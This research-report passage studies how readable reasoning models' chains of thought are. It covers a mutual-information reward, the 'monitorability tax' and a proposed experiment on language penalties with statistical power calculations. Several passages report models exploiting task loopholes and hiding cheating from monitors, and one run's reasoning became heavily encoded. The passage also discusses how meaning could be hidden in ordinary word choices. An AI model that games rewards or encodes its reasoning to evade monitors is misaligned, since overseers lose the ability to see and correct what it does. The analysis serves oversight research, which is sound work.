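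Anwar and colleagues tried to reward informativeness directly. Their method samples 16 attempts at a question and asks how much better each answer fits its own reasoning than the reasoning from the whole group:

$$\hat I_i=\log \pi(y_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(y_i\mid z_k,x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer in attempt $i$, $z_i$ is the reasoning before it, and $\pi$ is the model's own probability. If an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 chains, the average is about 0.14 and $\hat I$ is about 1.7. If the reasoning is so generic that the answer has the same probability after every chain, $\hat I$ is zero. Anwar and colleagues divide this estimate by the length of the answer, then scale and cap it before adding it to the reward.

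The formula also gives zero when 16 careful solutions all lead to the same short answer with high confidence. It rewards reasoning for distinguishing one answer from another, which may work better for code, where correct answers vary, than for arithmetic. It could also slightly discourage a model from settling on the one right answer, which might partly explain any drop in performance.

They tested the reward on the Python exercises, on hard maths problems, and on translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Each task had a loophole that let the model earn reward without doing the work properly. Some runs also rewarded the model when a monitor judged its reasoning to be honest. The table gives coverage on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case.

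| Reward | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor's approval and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The mutual-information reward had the highest coverage on all three tasks, and the model exploited the loopholes much less. Coverage is an imperfect measure, though, because detailed reasoning can evidently still mislead. In the maths column, rewarding the monitor's approval raised coverage almost as much as adding the mutual-information reward did, but the monitor became worse at spotting cheating.

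The Lean experiment gave weaker results when repeated with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Cheating fell from 83% of attempts with the task reward alone to 18% with all three rewards, but the monitor was right only 51% of the time. At that rate of cheating, a monitor that labelled every attempt honest would have been right about 82% of the time.

The effect on accuracy varied. In a test on science questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 81.6% with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% without it. When the prompt explained how the reward worked, the scores were 90.0% with it and 89.8% without it. The study doesn't explain why the 9.8-point drop disappeared. Coverage was about 3.8 with or without the reward, so any loss of accuracy came with very little improvement in coverage.

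On the Python and maths tasks, the reward could also lower accuracy when there was no loophole, though careful tuning mostly prevented this. A distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters needed more tuning on the maths problems and still gave fewer correct answers than a version rewarded only for real solutions.

The mutual-information reward can't replace a language penalty. It is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a private language that the model can decode would score as well as English. In one run on simple equations, the model also earned reward if a monitor predicted it would fail, and its reasoning became heavily encoded. That run had the highest mutual-information estimate, although the model mostly failed the task.

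Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the probabilities with a different model, so that reasoning in a code this model couldn't interpret would earn little reward. This would reward both legibility and informativeness, but they expect it to make training harder and have not tested it. Adding a word-count penalty to the existing reward would be simpler and would discourage language mixing, but it would not penalise a private language made of English words.

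### The monitorability tax

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues), the full paper behind OpenAI's 2025 finding, uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. The developer may have to deploy a slightly weaker model or spend more on running it.

The performance tax is narrower than the monitorability tax because it covers only the effect of a language penalty. A developer can incur a monitorability tax without using any penalty, since leaving the reasoning alone may mean giving up an improvement that pressure on its content would have brought.

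Suppose a model scores 80 when the developer leaves its reasoning alone, 82 with light pressure on the content, and 79 with a language penalty. The performance tax is the 1 point lost by adding the language penalty. The monitorability tax is the 2 points a developer forgoes by leaving the reasoning alone instead of putting pressure on its content. A developer that uses the language penalty and avoids pressure on the content scores 3 points below the highest-scoring model.

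The monitorability tax can also be entirely financial. A developer that replaced a compact code like IBM's with English reasoning might lose no accuracy but still spend far more on running the model. Baker and colleagues note that developers have an incentive to shorten reasoning to save money, and that shorter reasoning leaves monitors less to read.

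## Using a penalty to test whether a private language does useful work

Developers use language penalties to keep reasoning readable, but researchers could also use them as an experiment. If a model's strange text helps it in ways ordinary language can't, a copy trained to write plainly should perform worse. Unlike masking or cutting the strange text, training with a penalty gives the model a chance to adapt.

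### Where the idea comes from

1a3orn reasoned that if a model's language drifts at random, penalising the drift should not hurt performance. 1a3orn also predicted the effect of removing the strange text under other explanations. If the text is an efficient code, removing it should hurt performance a great deal. If it is vestigial, removing it should hurt performance slightly or not at all. If it clears the model's context for a fresh attempt, removing it should at least lower pass@k, the chance that one or more of $k$ attempts succeeds.

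Nobody appears to have published a full design for such an experiment, so the design here is a proposal. Its table of predictions, most of its controls and its invented numbers are original to this report. Published studies are cited where they support a particular step.

### The training runs

Researchers would take one checkpoint of a model that already writes strange text and continue its reinforcement learning in separate runs, or arms. In the free arm, the reward would depend only on whether answers are correct. The penalised arm would add a language penalty, which for text like o3's would have to come from a legibility grader. Both arms would use the same problems, number of attempts per question and length limit. The grader should also score the free arm's text, without affecting its reward, so that the researchers can compare the language in the two arms.

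Researchers would then compare accuracy on held-out problems, tokens used per answer, and speed of learning. Each arm should get the same amount of computation rather than the same number of training steps. If plain reasoning is 20% longer, the penalised model uses roughly 20% more computation at each step, so comparing the arms after equal steps would favour it.

The result means little unless the unpenalised model keeps writing strangely and the penalised model stops. DeepSeek's ablation came close to failing this condition, because its model hardly mixed languages even without the penalty. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* recommends tracking the reasoning throughout training instead of checking it at a single point. In this experiment, tracking would also show whether accuracy fell when the strange text disappeared.

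An experiment that starts from a model that already writes strangely tests whether the model can switch to plain language, not whether the strange language helped it learn what it knows. To test that, the researchers would need another pair of runs from a checkpoint before the model's language began to drift.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the penalised arm with the free arm.

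| If the strange text is | Final accuracy | Tokens per answer | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An efficient code that plain language can't match | Lower, even after long training | Probably more | Slower, levelling off at a lower score |
| A shorthand that only saves length | Equal, if the model has room to write more | More | Slower for the same computation |
| Filler that buys computation or clears the context | Roughly equal, if plain filler works as well | About the same | Little change or a brief loss |
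| Vestigial | Equal in the end | The same or fewer | A brief loss, then recovery |
| An artefact of unstable training, or random drift | Equal or higher | The same or fewer | Similar or faster |

Measuring only accuracy would miss a shorthand that only saves length, such as IBM's trained code. Some evidence suggests that natural drift isn't this kind of shorthand. DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations often save no tokens, and *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* describes a small experiment that its author also reads as evidence against compression.

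Filler is hard to tell from vestigial text in this test, because a penalised model can replace filler with ordinary words. One commenter on 1a3orn's typology describes chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind. If odd words do something similar for a model, an ordinary phrase presumably could too. Replacing the strange tokens with dots, as Biddulph suggested, would distinguish filler from vestigial text better than a penalty would.

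If the private language is vestigial text, we would expect a penalty to hurt performance only briefly, because the model is used to seeing those tokens and may do worse at first without them. If it is an artefact, the penalty might even improve performance by preventing wasted effort. Penalties helped in *ATLAS* (2026), a study of models that reason about images. The model scored 51.3% on a visual benchmark with all its penalties in place, 47.0% without the penalty for spamming special tokens, and 49.2% without the length penalty.

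Several explanations may be true of the same model. A code might help on the hardest tenth of problems and make no difference elsewhere, so the benefit could be hard to see in an average. The researchers should therefore also report results by difficulty, measuring each question's difficulty on the starting checkpoint.

### Why a loss says less than it seems to

If the penalty causes no lasting drop in accuracy, the model didn't need the strange language for those tasks, though it may still have used it. For example, cutting Mythos 5's card notation out of a finished attempt might seriously hurt accuracy even if penalising the notation during training would not hurt it at all.

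A lasting loss is harder to interpret, because the penalty itself can harm performance. The strange text might also be useful without being private. A reply in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* makes this point about DeepSeek. Even if the model had copied a person's maths shorthand exactly, a penalty on non-English text would still have applied, and requiring fully intelligible text could still have lowered performance. DeepSeek's slight loss is therefore as consistent with human shorthand as with a new language. To conclude that a private language did useful work, researchers would need a loss that persisted under the controls and evidence that competent readers couldn't follow the text.

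The absence of a loss is convincing only if the experiment could have detected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier method that included positive controls, which are cases where an effect is known to exist. A suitable control here would be a model taught a working code, such as IBM's, and limited to about 150 tokens per answer. English reasoning would rarely fit within that limit, so penalising the code should cause a large and lasting loss. If it didn't, the researchers should distrust a null result for o3-like text.

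### Competing rewards

Any extra reward can interfere with learning to answer correctly, especially under GRPO when the attempts at a question are all correct or all wrong.

A third arm would measure this interference with a sham penalty, equally strong but aimed at an irrelevant feature of the text. Training against a list of words has a precedent in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes reducing the reward for correct answers that contained many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, maths responses contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

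Words such as "wait" would be poor targets for the sham penalty, because a model may write "wait" when it is about to catch a mistake. Words with close synonyms, such as "therefore" and "however", would be safer. At the start of training, their use should vary between attempts at the same question about as much as the amount of strange text does. Giving both penalties the same weight isn't enough to match them, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

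Here is an invented example:

| Arm | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 70.0% |
| Language penalty | 68.0% |
| Sham penalty | 68.5% |

The language penalty appears to lower the score by 2 points. A sham penalty lowers it by 1.5 points without changing the strange language, so only the remaining half point is attributable to the language. Without the sham arm, the researchers would have overstated the language's value fourfold.

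The sham can't match the real penalty perfectly. Replacing "therefore" with "so" is probably easier than rewriting a whole style of reasoning. If so, the sham would understate the interference, and researchers would attribute too much of the loss to language.

Varying the strength of the language penalty would provide a further check. *ExpThink* (2026) shows how much the strength of a length penalty can matter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When correct but long answers kept 0.7 of their reward, the model scored 84.8% on MATH-500. The score fell to 82.2% when they kept 0.5, 70.4% when they kept 0.3, and 43.6% when they kept none. Much of that fall must have come from the reasoning shrinking from 2,343 tokens to 314.

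The useful comparison is between language penalties of different strengths that all remove the strange text. Suppose a weak penalty and a strong one both make the reasoning plain, but the weak one lowers the score by 0.5 points and the strong one by 4. Removing the strange text can't explain the extra 3.5-point drop, because both penalties remove it.

### Changes in length

A penalty on wording can also change how much a model writes. In the Mellum2 comparison, use of the words fell by a factor of twelve per response but only about 3.5 per thousand characters, so the responses seem to have shrunk from roughly 10,000 characters to 3,000. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* showed, using tighter token budgets, how much shortening responses can lower accuracy by itself.

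The researchers should therefore compare the arms at matched token budgets, for example 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. They could enforce each budget by inserting a sentence that tells the model time is up and making it answer, which is how Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) controlled length in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. This avoids adding a length reward that would compete with the other rewards.

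The test should compare the penalised and unpenalised models both at matched token budgets and without a tight limit. If the strange text only saves length, the penalised model should do worse at 2,000 tokens and catch up at 8,000. If the text is instead a code that plain language can't match, more tokens shouldn't be enough to close the gap.

### Choosing a measure of legibility

The penalised model may learn to score well with the grader without becoming easier to read. In ATLAS, a model rewarded for using special tokens wrote up to 18.7 of them per response once the researchers removed the spam penalty. A model trained against a legibility grader could similarly add reassuring phrases around an unchanged code. A separate grader not used in training would help catch this, but it might miss the same problems as the first. People should therefore read a random sample from every arm, without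 knowing which arm each text came from. Some of them should know Chinese, or whatever other languages the model mixes in.

A different kind of measure asks whether another reader can use the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models progressively longer portions of a strong model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The average over all the portions is the "transfer utility":

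$$U=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of portions and $\mu(x)$ is the weak models' accuracy after reading portion $x$. If their accuracy is 20% after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, $U$ is 52.5%. Reasoning in a private language should score low because its intermediate steps would mean little to another model.

Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Accuracy and transfer utility were only weakly correlated ($\rho=-0.35$), which is weak evidence that more accurate models write less legible reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked near the bottom for transfer utility, while Kimi K2 ranked third for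 accuracy and first for transfer utility. The 12 models also differ in size and training. Comparing arms that start from one checkpoint would remove most of those differences.

Transfer utility seems to matter for oversight in some subjects. When the researchers planted errors in the reasoning on maths problems, a larger share of Phi-3-Mini's warnings were right for models with high transfer utility (correlation 0.90). On science questions the correlation was 0.77, but it disappeared (−0.09) when the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a weak model can check a step of algebra but not a scientific fact it hasn't learned.

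Maths is therefore a better subject than GPQA for measuring transfer utility in the penalty experiment, and the researchers should match the length of the reasoning with and without the penalty. Longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility, so a penalty that made a model wordier could raise its score without making any sentence clearer.

The measure also can't replace tests with human readers, which Roytburg and colleagues didn't run. QwQ ranked fourth for transfer utility, although GPT-4o had graded much of its reasoning as illegible. The Chinese in QwQ's reasoning may explain the mismatch, but a weak model might also use shorthand that an English reader couldn't follow.

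### Meaning hidden in ordinary words

A penalised model might keep its private code and change only the vocabulary. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology points out that a model could describe a plan as firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. If it used these eight words as arbitrary signals, each choice would carry 3 bits ($\log_2 8=3$). The text would look like normal English, and if accuracy did not fall, the researchers would wrongly conclude that plain English was enough.

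1a3orn doubts that training would produce such a code. These words already differ in meaning, so a model can use those differences without inventing new ones, and hidden reasoning is difficult for models even when researchers try to teach it. The chance of such a code seems small for word choice alone, but if a private language is useful, a penalty gives the model a new reason to disguise it.

The control is to paraphrase the penalised model's reasoning and retest the model, preferably by training on the paraphrases as Roger did. If accuracy holds, the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. If it falls, the researchers should compare the drop with the one the same paraphrasing causes in the sham arm, since a careless paraphrase also introduces errors. Only a larger drop in the penalised model would suggest a hidden code.

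### Too little time to adapt

A penalised model may need more training to reach the same accuracy. Ending the experiment early would make a temporary loss look permanent.

Khatri and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that accuracy during reinforcement learning usually followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

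Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A lasting loss would appear as a lower $A$, while slower learning would appear mainly as a higher $C_{\text{mid}}$.

In this invented example, both models start at 40% and have a ceiling of 70%, with $B=1$. The penalised model needs 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain, while the unpenalised model needs 1,000.

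| GPU-hours | Free | Penalised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| 8,000 | 66.7% | 64.0% | 2.7 |
| 32,000 | 69.1% | 68.2% | 0.9 |

A study that stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would report a 5-point loss from the penalty, although the models can eventually perform equally well. The researchers should continue training both arms until the gap closes or has clearly stopped shrinking. If they fit curves, they should leave out the period just after they introduce the penalty, since the formula describes steady improvement and can't represent a brief fall in performance.

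Khatri and colleagues found that several common changes to training, including length penalties, mostly affected efficiency and barely changed the best performance a model could reach. They didn't test a language penalty, but their result is a reason to doubt that a performance drop seen in a short run would persist in a longer one. They also found that methods that look better with little computation can fall behind with more, so a short run might also miss a real drop.

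### How many questions

Even a well-controlled experiment needs enough data to distinguish a small loss from luck. Suppose accuracy really falls from 70% to 68%. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With independent attempts, each arm needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.68\times0.32)}{0.02^2}\approx 8{,}400$$

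GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a test with one attempt at each would reliably detect only drops in accuracy of about 13 points or more. Asking every question 42 times would produce more than 8,300 attempts, but they wouldn't be independent, because attempts at the same question share its difficulty.

Using the same questions in both arms helps a great deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Imagine 1,000 questions with one attempt per arm:

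| | Penalised model right | Penalised model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free model right | 580 | 120 |
| Free model wrong | 100 | 200 |

Of 1,000 questions, the free model gets 700 right and the penalised one 680. They agree on 780, so only the other 220 contribute to the difference. The standard error of the 2-point gap is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 if the models had answered different questions. Using the same questions for both models reduces the number needed to detect the gap from 8,400 to about 4,300.

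Repeated attempts reduce it further. Miller's formula for $K$ attempts per question is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variation between attempts at the same question in each arm, which averages out as $K$ grows. The term $\omega^2$ measures how far the true gap between the models varies from question to question, which doesn't average out. Splitting the variation in the example into $\sigma_A^2=\sigma_B^2=0.10$ and $\omega^2=0.02$, ten attempts per question cut the requirement to about 780 questions.

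With unlimited attempts, the test would still need about 390 questions, nearly twice as many as GPQA-Diamond has. On these assumptions, if the aim is to generalise to similar questions, GPQA-Diamond alone could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 2.8 points, however many times it was repeated.

Miller works through a case with 198 questions and two less similar models, in which going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller's stated assumptions imply $\omega^2=1/12$, but the calculation uses 1/9. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

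The comparison with the sham arm needs far more attempts. Detecting the half-point gap between 68.5% and 68% would take about 136,000 independent attempts per arm, since halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can do these calculations. It estimates power, including when two models tend to get the same questions wrong, and corrects for making many comparisons. The correction matters here because three arms tested on four benchmarks allow 12 pairwise comparisons, and if these were independent there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

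### How many training runs

Testing on more questions measures the trained models more precisely, but it can't show whether another run of the same training would give the same result. Each run depends on a random seed, which affects the order of the problems and the attempts the model makes. Khatri and colleagues trained three models with the same method and estimated an error margin of about ±2 percentage points on the ceiling, which is as large as the whole loss in the invented example.

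Suppose final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between one unpenalised run and one penalised run then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even if accuracy is measured perfectly. Detecting a 2-point loss with 80% power would take five or six runs per arm, and detecting a half-point loss would take more than 60. Using the same seeds and problem order in each arm might slightly reduce the number of runs needed, but the runs diverge once the models start writing different attempts.

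The random seed also affects which language a model develops, as it did in Clark and colleagues' runs without penalties. One unpenalised run might develop a useful code when others don't, so researchers should report how often this happens as well as the average loss.

Comparing two free runs in the same way as a free run and a penalised one would show how large a gap can appear without a penalty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar null test on two samples from the same model. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error were 2 points, such software would report between 0.8 and 1.2 points, and a chance difference could easily look real.

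To claim that a penalty does not reduce performance, researchers need to decide before training what loss would be too small to matter, perhaps 1 point, and then show that the plausible range lies within that limit. Failing to detect a loss is not enough. For example, an estimated loss of 0.3 points with a 90% confidence interval from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 2.1 would be inconclusive, because the loss could exceed 1 point. An interval from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 0.9 would support the claim.

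Six runs in each of three arms would make 18 runs. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours per 8-billion-parameter run in their main comparisons. At that maximum, 18 runs would take 288,000 GPU-hours. Smaller models would need much less compute, but researchers would first have to find one that writes strange text without being taught to.
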